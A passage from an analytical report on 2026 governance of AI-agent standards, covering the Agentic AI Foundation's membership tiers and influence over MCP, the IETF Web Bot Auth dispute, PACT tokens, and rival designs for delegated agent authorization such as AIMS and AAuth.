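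The promise would be safest in the AAIF's charter, which defines the board's powers. The foundation's membership page makes all benefits subject to this charter but doesn't set out its terms. Under the Linux Foundation's *The FINOS AI Supplemental Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, the board of a similar fund for the finance industry can amend the fund's charter with the Linux Foundation's approval. If the AAIF has the same arrangement, its board could probably give itself more power over projects, but it would still need a Lead Maintainer to propose any change to MCP's own governance rules.

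The board can also influence MCP without changing its text. It decides how to spend the foundation's money and whether a competing protocol can join the foundation. It also receives proposals from seven working groups it has set up, including one on identity and trust. A maintainer can ignore such a proposal, but may not want to if all the largest users of MCP have endorsed it.

### What membership buys

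The Agentic AI Foundation listed these terms on 22 October 2026:

| Tier | Dues | Place on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight members | $350,000 or $370,000 | A guaranteed seat for each |
| Gold | $200,000 or $220,000 | One shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $95,000 | None listed |
| Associate | Free | No seat and no vote |

Organizations that haven't joined the Linux Foundation pay more. Silver dues also depend on the number of employees, so a two-person firm would pay $5,000 if it had joined the Linux Foundation and $10,000 otherwise. Only approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can be Associates.

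The eight Platinum members are the three co-founders and the five companies that supported them at the launch. They fill every Platinum place, so a ninth company can't buy a guaranteed seat. Shopify's Zhong Wu took the shared Gold seat in January 2026. At least 29 more organizations joined at the Gold level that year, including JPMorgan Chase and Huawei. If they all paid the listed dues, they contributed at least $5.8 million, about twice as much as the eight Platinum members, but all Gold members share one seat.

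When the AAIF launched, The Stack reported that each Platinum member had paid $350,000 to ensure its "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The quoted words came from the foundation's list of benefits, which still included them in April 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*). By October the foundation had replaced them with "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy, but it hadn't changed the Platinum dues or the guaranteed seats.

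The board also appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to set the requirements for new projects and review applications. Anyone can watch its meetings or the recordings. In July 2026 its members still came from the same eight companies, with Anthropic's representative as chair and Microsoft's as co-chair.

The working groups have become more open. Nalley at first described their chairs as coming from the Platinum and Gold tiers. By May the chairs included people from Cisco and Shopify, neither a Platinum member (Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*). Under the October terms, Silver members can also chair a group and Associates can propose one. These changes give smaller members more influence over proposals, but not over the board's decisions on them.

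### Who is missing

Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, joined as an Associate in May 2026. It can take part in discussions about how agents should prove their identity or get permission to spend a customer's money, but it can't vote on what the foundation does. The University of Washington and the U.S. Army joined on the same terms. A non-profit can pay for more influence by becoming a Gold member, as the Gates Foundation did in October, but few consumer groups could afford the $200,000.

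Websites are represented mainly by the companies that sell them services. Shopify runs online shops for many small merchants, and Cloudflare protects websites from unwanted traffic. Both know the problems of small sites well. But a restaurant owner might want a cheap way to turn away agents that hoard reservations, while Cloudflare would prefer to sell that service.

These gaps matter less because MCP is voluntary, unlike the boiler code, which manufacturers had to follow. A restaurant can ignore the protocol, and an agent can't use MCP to enter a booking system whose owner hasn't installed it. This is a good defense of MCP while most diners still book for themselves, but it will weaken if many of them leave booking to agents that choose only from restaurants they can reach.

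### Can Platinum members buy a favourable rule?

Foundation dues don't buy votes on MCP itself. Google could pay its dues every year and still lose every argument about the protocol, whereas the recruits in *Allied Tube* voted directly on the electrical code. This largely answers the charge that companies can buy control of MCP, but it doesn't address Anthropic's influence, which comes from having invented the protocol and employing its Lead Maintainers.

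Anyone can also propose a change, and outsiders have had some success. MCP Apps, a January 2026 extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a chat, drew on OpenAI's work and a community project called MCP-UI. Nalley credits the AAIF's neutral governance for the cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI had adopted MCP nine months before the foundation existed, so the two companies might have cooperated without it.

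It is harder for an outsider to become a decision-maker. A volunteer needs months of regular work to become a Maintainer, which is easier for someone whose employer pays for the time. Maintainers are also expected to have "a strong bias towards MCP's design philosophy", according to the governance document. This expectation probably makes the protocol more coherent, but it favours people who already agree with its founders.

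Another defence is that the companies watch one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell competing models, and AWS, Microsoft and Google sell competing cloud services. If Anthropic tried to make MCP work better with Claude than with ChatGPT, OpenAI would notice and could stop supporting it. This rivalry protects the large companies from each other quite well, but it does much less for outsiders when the large companies want the same thing. Google and Microsoft competed in browsers, for example, but still proposed EME together with Netflix.

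Many members might agree on identity rules. GoDaddy, the world's largest seller of domain names, joined as a Gold member in May. Its chief strategy officer argued in the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announcement that every agent needs "a verifiable identity tied to a real organization". This requirement would help a booking service find out who is responsible for a badly behaved agent. It would also bring customers to GoDaddy and to the foundation's many identity and security firms, and it could shut out hobbyists who have no organization. The proposal might still be right, but nobody on the board has a strong reason to speak for hobbyists.

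### What MCP's maintainers have actually decided

The July 2026 changelog is a better test of capture than the membership fees because it lists decisions, each with its proposal number. Most of these decisions, such as the removal of sessions, don't obviously favour any company.

The maintainers' decision to deprecate a feature called Sampling deserves more suspicion. Sampling let an MCP server use the AI model in the user's application, so a small developer could build a tool that summarized restaurant reviews without paying for a model. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog advises developers to connect directly to a model provider instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell that service, so the cost of the model moves from the user's application to the toolmaker, and the model companies gain customers.

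This is still weak evidence of capture. Somebody had to pay for the model under the old arrangement too, so the companies' total income may hardly change. Few applications had supported Sampling, and dropping a little-used feature makes a protocol easier to maintain. Developers can also keep using Sampling for at least twelve months. Even so, if more small toolmakers had a say in the decision, the body might have weighed the cost to them differently.

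The end of open registration could also have hurt small developers, but its replacement is cheap and addresses a real abuse. The changelog attributes the change to an ordinary edit request rather than a SEP, even though the governance document requires a SEP for changes to the specification. The request was public, but a SEP sets out the reasons for a change and makes it easier for outsiders to find and challenge.

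The maintainers' speed is the easiest advantage to verify. They published five versions of MCP in 20 months, while the W3C took more than five years to publish EME. Within three months of the March 2025 revision, they corrected how MCP divided the roles of tool servers and authorization servers. A slower body might have left a known weakness in place while thousands of companies built on the protocol.

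Rapid changes are hard on small developers, however. The July release introduced a policy that maintainers give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, but it also removed sessions and the opening handshake outright. A server can continue to support older versions if its developers maintain both the old and new versions. Amazon can assign a team to that work, whereas a two-person firm may have to postpone its own product.

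So far, the maintainers have written rules for checking permits and left each service to choose which agents it trusts. That could change, as Nalley lists "registry-based trust" and conformance testing among the possible answers to the problem of unknown clients. A registry of approved agents would be a trust list. In April 2026 the AAIF offered its Gold members early access to "conformance programs", but by October it had dropped those words from the list of benefits.

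## The IETF dispute over signed bots, 2025 to 2026

Many restaurants have a website but no MCP server. An agent can still book a table by filling in the form on the website, as a person would. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets agents, search crawlers and other automated programs sign their requests to ordinary web pages, so the site can check which service sent them.

Sites have long relied on two weaker clues to identify bots, the user agent string and the network address. The user agent string is a line of text that every browser or bot sends to name itself, but any program can copy another's. Bot operators publish the network addresses they use, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers and keep reassigning them.

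### How a site checks a signed request

Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google, describe the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the draft that the IETF's Web Bot Auth group adopted. An agent's visit to the restaurant's website would go as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key. It publishes the matching public key in a file on its own domain, normally at a fixed address that the protocol reserves for this purpose.
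2. When the agent requests the booking page, it attaches the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and a pointer to the key file.
3. The restaurant's server fetches the key file and stores a copy for later requests. A company that filters the site's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do this job instead.
4. The server or the filtering company checks the signature against the key. If they match, it records the request under the address of the key file.
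5. The site serves the page, slows the agent down or refuses it. The protocol has no rules for this decision.

Sites recognize an operator by the address of its key file, so the operator can replace a key without rebuilding trust. If a key is stolen, however, the operator can only delete it from the file, and sites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies.

A signature must cover the site's domain, but it need not cover the page or the contents of the booking form. Anyone who intercepts a signature that covers only the domain can reuse it on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*.

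### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that file signed the request. The restaurant therefore learns which service sent the agent, but not which diner the agent is working for, whether she agreed to a deposit, or whether the agent plans to reserve twelve tables and resell them. Meunier and Major state explicitly that a signature doesn't show whether an agent is benign or has permission. They also accept that a badly behaved operator can abandon one address and set up another, since they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognize them.

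The group's charter imposes most of these limits. The IETF's *WG Action* (2025), the notice announcing the charter, rules out authenticating the person behind an agent, defining a vocabulary for what bots intend, assigning reputations to bots, and specifying techniques for detecting bots that don't sign.

Even two signatures don't prove delegation. Suppose the diner's agent uses a web browser that another company runs on its servers, and both companies sign the request. The restaurant can tell that both handled it, but not that the agent's company authorized the browser company to act for it. Meunier and Major leave proof of that authorization to other specifications.

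### Deployment ahead of the standard

Rijo's dates, together with the IETF's records, show how far the companies were ahead of the standards group:

| Date | Companies | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cloudflare publishes the design | Meunier submits the first draft |
| 1 July 2025 | Cloudflare adds signatures to its Verified Bots Program and opens a trial of paid crawling | |
| 21 July 2025 | | First session, in Madrid |
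| 28 August 2025 | Cloudflare adds a category for signed agents | |
| 23 October 2025 | | The steering group approves a charter |
| 30 October 2025 | Cloudflare publishes a format for lists of signing agents, with Amazon | |
| April 2026 | | The group misses its deadline for the main specifications |
| May 2026 | Google publishes instructions for checking its agent's signatures | |
| 1 September 2026 | | The group adopts its first draft |

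Cloudflare's Verified Bots Program is a list of bots that Cloudflare recognizes. The list is separate from the protocol, so an operator must register its key file with Cloudflare before its signed traffic counts as verified. A later category covers agents that take instructions from many different users, rather than crawlers that work for one company.

Paid crawling lets a site charge a bot for each page, which works only if the site can identify the bot. Cloudflare therefore had a commercial use for the protocol months before the IETF agreed to work on it. This gave Cloudflare a reason to want a quick standard that closely resembled its product, though that doesn't make the protocol a bad one.

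Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare proposed the IETF group. *Web Bot Authentication*, the IETF request for a session, cited "strong and urgent interest" and "reasonable alignment on the way forward", though the session would need to confirm that alignment. In Madrid, Nottingham presented the background, including an estimate that 30% of traffic came from neither people nor browsers, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. Google, OpenAI and the BBC also presented, and they and others discussed uses including content licensing, according to *webbotauth* (2025), a machine-generated summary of the session.

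### The Montréal meeting

The group met in Montréal on 4 November 2025, twelve days after it received its charter. The chairs had scheduled detailed proposals. Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected that the group should first work out what problem it was solving, and the chairs dropped the proposals to discuss that instead, according to the IETF (2025) minutes.

Rescorla argued that the internet is for users, and he didn't care what happened to the bots. He wanted to preserve anonymous browsing. He thought the group should ask how to protect sites from bots that generate heavy traffic, which can be done without telling one bot from another.

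Daniel Gillmor gave the example that other participants kept returning to. In it, Consumer Reports sends out a bot to check what prices a shop shows to an anonymous customer. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices, which makes the test worthless. Samuel Schlesinger found this example very compelling and thought it would be bad if the group's work let a site block Consumer Reports.

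Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF, asked whether sites cared who a bot was or only how it behaved. She thought identity was a poor proxy for good behaviour. Robocalls with an A grade had already shown this. Nottingham conceded a related risk, that sites may come to favour a few established bots because bots build up reputations over time.

Meunier admitted that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said its backers also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet, given that their traffic looks different from a person's. This is a reasonable reply to Rescorla, because a site that can't identify bots may block all of them, including the one Consumer Reports runs.

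Slides posted on the IETF site for the meeting included a prediction that sites would use the protocol to block their "opponents". One example pair was Walmart and Amazon, and another was governments and watchdogs. Cooper expected commercial companies to be fine and wanted the group to focus on well-meaning independents with little money. Gillmor doubted that signatures would end the contest between sites and disguised bots. If it continued, he said, the protocol's only effect would be to give well-resourced providers a fast lane.

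At the end, David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and should have held another exploratory session. He acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. The minutes show that the group lacked the "reasonable alignment" Nottingham had hoped for, but they are short notes and don't include a count of supporters, so they can't show how the whole group was divided.

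### The anonymous alternative

The group went back to use cases. In April 2026 it held an online meeting where Nottingham, Rescorla and others presented, according to the chairs' slides (IETF, 2026). That month Nottingham (2026) also revised *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a draft meant to help the group settle its scope.

Rescorla had meanwhile developed a rival design with Richard Barnes of Cisco. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that each bot register with an organization called an anchor. The anchor checks that the bot meets published conditions, which might include that its operator is a registered company, and then gives the bot a signed endorsement.

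When the bot visits a new site, it proves that it holds an endorsement from the anchor and hasn't already used it at this site in the current period. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that reveals nothing beyond the statement being proved. The site then gives the bot a credential for a limited number of requests, so it can cap each bot's traffic without learning which bot it is. A shop that wanted to block Consumer Reports would have to refuse every bot with the same anchor, unless something else, such as a network address, identified the bot.

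Anonymity prevents a site from keeping a list of individual bots to admit or refuse, and from checking afterwards what one of them did. If registration is cheap, a badly behaved operator can also register many times. Somebody also has to run the anchors. Rescorla and Barnes compare them to certificate authorities, each with its own policy, but note that a large content delivery network, a company like Cloudflare that hosts or carries many sites, might run one. It could then refuse to endorse bots it didn't want, even though the sites themselves could no longer single out a bot.

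In July 2026 the IETF (2026) agenda gave the two designs 40 minutes each. On 1 September the group adopted Meunier and Major's design. By then, Meunier and Major had responded to the critics by adding a section on what a valid signature does and doesn't establish, and a statement that a site learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, not even whether it is automated.

Other changes are less welcome. In the June version, Meunier and Major noted that if sites found keys through a shared public list, someone would control entry to it, which made its governance a problem. The September version leaves this out, although it cites Cloudflare's work on a registry. It also no longer prohibits keys tied to a particular person and only explains why they are a bad idea.

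The group remained far behind its timetable. Under its charter, it should have sent its two main specifications to the steering group by April and its operational advice, including the effects on the openness of the web, by August. After both dates had passed, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page still listed no documents for these milestones. The IETF next met in San Francisco on 14–20 November 2026, and it is unclear whether the group made any further decisions there.

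### EFF and the AI Preferences group

EFF, which had led the opposition to EME, joined the dispute in June 2026. Noble (2026) argued in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that Web Bot Auth would let sites block "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid". Sites that admitted only approved signed bots could demand licence fees from everyone else. Archivists, researchers, new companies and makers of accessibility tools would lose access to pages that anyone can read free in a browser.

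EFF accepted that bots can overload sites and called the group's wish to stop this a positive goal, but it objected to using identification to do so, as Rescorla had in Montréal.

EFF's complaint also targeted the AI Preferences group, whose signals would let a publisher allow search but not training, for example. The signals would go into robots.txt, the file websites have long used to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. EFF worries that the signals could become legally binding in some countries, which would let publishers ban even uses that copyright law allows.

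The group has struggled to agree on a vocabulary for the signals. Publishers want to treat search engines and chatbots differently, though both may read a page to answer a question. Open Future's *Inside the battle for the future of the web* (2025) quotes a Business Insider article that calls the future of the web in the age of AI answers "one of the thorniest issues" the IETF had ever faced. By spring 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms from its vocabulary and was making little progress between meetings, according to minutes on its site.

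The two efforts are more powerful together because crawlers can easily ignore a publisher's preferences if the publisher can't tell which crawler is visiting. Meunier and Major list matching a signed crawler to its name in robots.txt as one use of their protocol. A company that filters traffic could combine the two standards and enforce the preferences itself.

EFF's argument is less convincing about what would happen without signatures. Sites already block bots by guessing from addresses and behaviour, which probably hurts unfamiliar researchers and archivists too. Signatures would make it easier to block or admit a particular bot. Which of these matters more depends on what sites want, and EFF reasonably points out that many now want to be paid.

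### The case for signatures

Websites, including those that run on donations or thin margins, have to pay for the servers that respond to bots. Rescorla and Barnes, who are trying to limit identification, cite a report that bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic.

Bots' share of web traffic is disputed. In June 2026 Cloudflare said that automated visitors made about 58% of web requests. According to the blog ai.rud.is, Davi Ottenheimer objected that this figure covers only requests for HTML pages, and that people still make about two thirds of all requests. Both figures can be true, because a browser loading a page for a person usually also requests many images and scripts that a crawler may skip. Counting all requests therefore raises people's share. Neither figure measures how much of the bot traffic is unwanted.

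Agents also create a problem that older bots didn't. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that agents act for millions of people but servers see only the intermediary. If a thousand diners use the same agent service and one of them hoards tables, the restaurant can't block her without blocking the other 999. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's answer is a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account at the agent service.

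This would be fairer to the other diners than a general block. But it also moves towards identifying the person behind the agent, which the charter had excluded. How much privacy she would lose depends on how long her code stays the same and whether different sites receive the same one. Rijo adds that a new coalition with unnamed members is taking agent identity to the IETF. Outsiders can't judge whether the coalition serves its members' interests without knowing who they are.

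One clear advantage of signatures is that small developers can afford them. Meunier and Major point out that a bot in the cloud usually distinguishes itself from its neighbours by using dedicated network addresses, which are expensive to buy and take specialist knowledge. A domain name and a key cost very little, so the two-person firm with a dinner agent can identify itself as reliably as Google can, though it still has to persuade sites to let it in.

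### PACT and the missing issuers

Signatures identify bots, but sites also want to know which visitors are people. On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. The tokens would build on Privacy Pass, the protocol behind Apple's tokens, and use the same kind of blind signature. An organization that already has good reason to believe a visitor is human would issue a token, which the visitor could then use anonymously at another site.

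Mozilla's reasons differ somewhat from Cloudflare's. In *Keeping the Web Open and Private in the Bot Era*, Mozilla's Dennis Jackson (2026) wrote that sites were responding to abusive bots with endless CAPTCHAs and login demands, which damage privacy and open access. Anonymous tokens would be better than a web where people need an account to read any restaurant's menu.

The announcement didn't say who may issue tokens. The blog ai.rud.is, whose author has worked on internet-wide measurement, accepts most of the cryptography but calls the choice of issuers "the whole ballgame". Google could easily vouch for its hundreds of millions of logged-in users, but a public library probably couldn't vouch for its own users unless sites agreed to trust it. The blog compares PACT to Google's abandoned Web Environment Integrity. PACT replaces proof of an unmodified browser with proof of a human user, but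 the blog argues that the same small group of companies would decide who is legitimate.

ai.rud.is lists visitors who may have no issuer to turn to, such as archive crawlers, security scanners, feed readers, people who use the anonymity network Tor, and people with old hardware. Tokens would also be worth stealing or selling. An issuer could respond by limiting how many each person gets, but it would need some stable way to recognize that person, and a certified device is the obvious one. PACT could then end up depending on hardware attestation after all.

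In June, the blog also criticized the lack of an IETF draft for PACT. But by July, engineers including Meunier had written drafts for MoLE, a system that grew out of PACT, and Rescorla and Barnes borrowed from MoLE for their anonymous bots. The MoLE drafts call the issuer's role the "anchor" and explain how the parties exchange credentials. They leave others to decide which organizations can be anchors and who can challenge a refusal.

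### How an optional signal could become a requirement

None of these companies has proposed shutting out visitors who lack a token or signature. The blog ai.rud.is describes how this could happen anyway, through what it calls a ratchet. At first, a token only spares a visitor a CAPTCHA. As more people carry one, site operators grow more suspicious of those who don't, and each operator adjusts their site's settings a little.

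Some invented numbers show why this would be rational. Suppose a booking site gets 900 visits that it wants and 100 that it doesn't, and that no unwanted visitor can obtain a token:

| Wanted visits with a token | Visits without a token | Unwanted share of those | Wanted visits lost by refusing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 11% | 810 |
| 50% | 550 | 18% | 450 |
| 95% | 145 | 69% | 45 |

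If 10% of wanted visitors have tokens, refusing everyone without one would ruin the business. If 95% have them, the site loses 45 wanted visits and blocks all the unwanted ones. A Tor user without a token who behaves exactly as before is then in a group that is 69% unwanted, up from 11%, only because other people have obtained tokens. This can happen without any change to the standards or unreasonable behavior by any single site.

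The numbers overstate the effect, since some unwanted visitors would buy or steal tokens. The ratchet is also weaker for Web Bot Auth than for PACT. People don't sign their requests, so a restaurant can't refuse all unsigned visits without losing its human customers. It could only get stricter with unsigned visits that look automated. Meunier and Major say a site can learn nothing from a missing signature. For visits that look automated, that is fair while few bots sign, but it would stop being true if nearly all welcome bots did.

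Email signatures are a partial precedent. John Levine advised the Montréal meeting to learn from three decades of experience with spam and reputation in email. Mail providers used signatures for years as one clue among many, and in 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require them from bulk senders. But the two companies made that decision publicly, so people knew whom to hold responsible.

By late 2026 there was little sign that web bots would be required to sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the system experimental, and advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, and by the end of the month few carried a signature, according to findings by the security firm DataDome reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).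 A site that required signatures would turn away most of Muse's visits.

But the conditions that could make signing a requirement are developing. OpenAI and Amazon also sign requests from their agents, and card companies have built payment schemes on the same foundation. The protocol already lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. A good test would be to send identical automated requests to many sites, with and without a signature, every few months. If the unsigned requests fared steadily worse, that would show that signing was becoming a requirement.

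### Comparison with EME

EFF has fought both disputes on similar grounds, but the technologies differ in what they keep closed:

| | EME | Web Bot Auth | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open part | Commands between the page and the browser | The whole method of signing and checking | The cryptography, so far |
| Closed part | The decryption module and the terms for getting it | The lists of bots that sites and filtering companies accept | Possibly the choice of issuers, which is undecided |
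| Who may be shut out | Browsers without a licensed module | Unknown bots and those that need to stay anonymous | People and programs that no issuer will vouch for |
| In use before a standards body approved it | Yes | Yes | Not when its backers announced it |

Web Bot Auth is much more open than EME. Maddock could implement everything the W3C published but still needed a secret module from Google to play a film. A developer can build all of Web Bot Auth from the draft, and several people have released open-source versions. Any site can write its own list, whereas a small film site could hardly create its own DRM system. Many sites will leave the list to Cloudflare, but they can overrule its choices or switch to a competitor without replacing the protocol.

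Web Bot Auth could also shut out different people than EME did. EME mostly affected browser makers and viewers who wanted to play films. Under Web Bot Auth, a site could refuse access to any kind of page, and it could refuse an organization because of what that organization was trying to find out. For example, a shop that charges some customers more has a strong reason to keep Consumer Reports away, whereas a film company had no particular reason to keep Metastream's users from watching.

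Web Bot Auth probably would have continued even if the IETF had refused to work on it. Cloudflare had run it for 14 months before the group adopted a draft, and the IETF had already published the general standard for signing web requests that it depends on in February 2024. The companies could have continued with their own version, as browser makers could have with EME. A refusal would have denied them the IETF's name, as it did with wiretaps, but critics would not have won the changes they got after Montréal.

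PACT is easier to influence because its backers announced it before they had a working system to defend. Public criticism alone stopped Web Environment Integrity at a similar stage, but Mozilla, which opposed that proposal, is one of the companies that launched PACT.

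## Rival designs for agent identity and delegated permission in 2026

A restaurant can use a Web Bot Auth signature to identify the service that sent an agent, but not to check whether a diner authorized the agent to pay a deposit. In 2026, several groups proposed different ways to check that authorization. Their designs differ most when one agent passes a job to another, because the last company in the chain has never dealt with the diner or the agent she chose.

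### From the diner to the payment service

Suppose a diner asks her agent to book a table for Friday and allows a deposit of up to $50. Her agent contacts the booking service's agent, which finds a table with a $30 deposit and calls a payment service. If the booking agent forwarded the token it got from her agent, a thief would have more places to steal the token and more places to use it.

In a July 2026 draft on the IETF site, Pieter Kasselman and five co-authors recommend exchanging the token instead, using OAuth and other existing standards. Under their approach, the booking would go roughly as follows:

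1. The dinner agent's maker gives it an identifier and a short-lived credential to prove it. The AI model inside the agent never sees the credential, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing it.
2. The diner logs in to the booking service's authorization server and approves the booking. The server gives the dinner agent an access token.
3. The dinner agent sends the token with its request to the booking agent, which checks that the token is current and meant for it.
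4. The booking agent takes the token to the authorization server and exchanges it for a grant, a signed statement addressed to the payment company's authorization server.
5. The payment company's server decides whether to accept the grant. If it does, it issues a new token for the payment service.
6. The booking agent uses the new token to pay the deposit.

With invented amounts and times, the three documents might contain the following:

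| | Access token (step 2) | Grant (step 4) | Payment token (step 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The diner | The diner | The diner |
| Agent | Dinner agent | Booking agent | Booking agent |
| Audience, or where it works | Booking agent | Payment company's authorization server | Payment service |
| Scope | Book one table for Friday, with a deposit of up to $50 | Charge $30 | Charge $30 once |
| Expiry | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |

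A thief who stole the payment token could do much less with it than with the diner's original permission, but only if the authorization servers limit what the token allows. The IETF's token exchange standard lets an agent request a narrower scope but doesn't require the server to narrow it, so a server could still issue a payment token for any amount. Ordinary OAuth scopes are also just short labels, such as "read calendar". To express a $50 limit, the companies need an extension and an agreed format.

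The payment token no longer names the dinner agent. The exchange standard has an optional field that lists earlier agents in the chain, but the payment service isn't supposed to base its decision on them.

Inside the booking service, the request may pass through many small programs. Kasselman and colleagues want these programs to use a "transaction token", which is tied to one booking and its amount. An attacker who finds the token in a log file can't use it to make a larger payment. If a payment looks risky, the authorization server can send an approval prompt to the diner's phone. The authorization server has to record the approval, so clicking "yes" in the dinner agent's app isn't enough.

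### Cancelling and tracing the payment

If the diner changes her mind after two minutes, the booking service's authorization server can cancel its own token, but the payment company issued a separate one. That second token keeps working until it expires, unless the payment company learns of the cancellation. Companies can subscribe to each other's security alerts through a standard from the OpenID Foundation, which also published South's paper. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to act on an alert without undue delay, but they make subscribing optional. A payment company that doesn't subscribe could therefore follow their advice fully and still take the deposit.

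Kasselman and colleagues are stricter about logs. Each deployment must keep tamper-evident records of the agent, the user, the service, the requested action, the decision, the time, a number that links related requests, and any revocations and their causes. To investigate a disputed charge, the diner's bank would need to match records from up to three companies. They want operators to be able to reconstruct the whole chain, but they don't give anyone the right to demand another company's logs.

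### AIMS and the existing authorization servers

Kasselman and his co-authors call their model an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The slides mentioned earlier showed them looking for a home for it at the IETF, and they found one in WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), a working group on how running programs identify themselves to one another. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists AIMS among that group's drafts. The group may have changed some details since July.

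AIMS doesn't need a new kind of server. A company that makes agents runs an identity system for them, and a company that offers a service runs an authorization server or pays someone else to. This leaves power roughly where it is today. In the dinner example, the booking service decides which agents can request tokens, and the payment company decides whose grants to accept. A new booking service with valid grants still has to get onto the payment company's trust list.

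A February version on Kasselman's GitHub page has three authors, from Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services and Zscaler. By July, people from OpenAI, Ping Identity and Okta had joined them. Ping and Okta sell authorization servers, so they benefit from a design that keeps those servers at the centre. But the approach also has a good technical justification, since engineers have spent more than a decade finding and fixing OAuth's weaknesses.

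A more serious problem is that WIMSE's methods come from corporate computing. An employer can require its software suppliers to trust one company login, so its agents can move between the suppliers' systems fairly easily. The diner has no login that her agent's maker, the booking service and the payment company all trust. AIMS has a method for agents to cross between companies, but the companies' authorization servers must already have a reason to trust each other.

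### Hardt's AAuth and the person server

Dick Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard in 2012 and now works at Hellō, a login company. In *AAuth Protocol*, Hardt (2026) proposes a new protocol instead of another OAuth extension. In OAuth, the authorization server usually acts on behalf of the service, so a diner who uses five booking sites gives permission in five places. Hardt adds a "person server" that acts on behalf of the diner. She chooses it much as she would an email provider, and it handles her agent's permissions across many sites.

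The diner can first approve a mission, a plain-language description of the task. When her agent contacts the booking service, the service signs a statement of the access it requires. The agent sends this statement to the person server, which compares it with the mission and, if necessary, asks the diner. The person server then issues a token for the booking service, valid for at most an hour. For more control, a booking service can have its own server make the final decision.

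To pay the deposit, the booking service becomes an agent itself. It signs a request with its own key and sends it to the diner's person server. It includes the token it received from the dinner agent as evidence that it is working for her. The person server treats the payment as a new request. If the server approves the payment, the new token can't outlast the old one.

The new token can allow things that the old one didn't. Hardt deliberately left out a rule that permission must narrow at each step, and gives the example of a flight booking service that has to charge a card through a payment processor. Neither the traveller nor the agent could have charged the card directly, so charging isn't a narrower version of any permission they had. The example is realistic, but without the rule the diner depends on the person server's judgement. If the person server approves a $500 deposit, no limit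 in the earlier token will stop the payment. Hardt expects that AI systems could eventually make some of these judgements.

The booking service and the payment service each see a different pseudonym for the diner, which makes it harder for them to combine what they know about her. This protection is limited, because an agent uses the same key everywhere and the services could compare keys. Neither token names the dinner agent. Hardt removed the field for earlier agents in the 25 September version because a payment service can't evaluate an agent it has no relationship with. South wanted the permit to name both the person and the agent, whereas Hardt leaves that record with the person server.

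Cancelling is easier here than in AIMS. The person server has a record of every step in the chain, so it can contact the booking service and the payment service itself when the diner changes her mind. If a service doesn't accept cancellation messages, its token still works until it expires.

This makes the person server very powerful. It can see which services the diner's agent tries to use and often why, and an attacker who broke into it could affect every agent it manages. Hardt's main answer is that the diner can move to another person server at any time. But a booking service can demand a contract or payment from a person server, or refuse to deal with it. If most booking services accept only a few well-known person servers, the diner will have little choice. Google and Apple would have a large advantage because they already have accounts for hundreds of millions of people.

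Hellō could benefit too, and it wrote one of the four known implementations of AAuth, all of which Hardt describes as "exploratory". The protocol has simpler modes without a person server, so a restaurant could start by checking only the agent's signature.

### The other AAuth

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) describes an unrelated OAuth extension with the same name. It is meant for customer service agents that people reach by phone or text message, where a login page is awkward. White (2025) used the name in *AAuth* 11 months before Hardt posted a first draft in April 2026.

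Businesses often give such agents a master account that can act for any customer. Rosenberg and White worry that the AI model might mix up two patients and order a prescription for the wrong one. In their design, the agent asks the caller for several personal details, such as a name, a birth date and the last four digits of a Social Security number. The agent passes these to the business's authorization server, which issues a token for one customer only if all the details match. If the model invents a birth date, the combination probably won't match any real customer, so the agent won't get a token.

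This is a clever protection against a confused model, but it does little to stop a thief, who may have bought the correct details online. Rosenberg and White do recognize that public facts are risky, since a model might have learned a famous actor's birthday in training.

The Rosenberg and White draft covers only the first step of the dinner example. It has no procedure for one agent to call another, and it leaves parts of the basic exchange to be filled in. It wouldn't create a powerful new intermediary, because the business runs the authorization server and already has the customer records. The draft expired in April 2026. By then Rosenberg was working on a broader effort, the agent protocol session in Vienna.

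### Decentralized identifiers and KYA-OS

Other designs are meant to work without a central login. A decentralized identifier is a name linked to a public key that others can look up without an account at a particular company. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to anyone. The diner could sign a credential that lets her agent book one table and pay up to $50. The agent could then sign a narrower one that lets the booking agent pay $30. The payment service would check the signatures and confirm that neither agent had granted more permission than it had.

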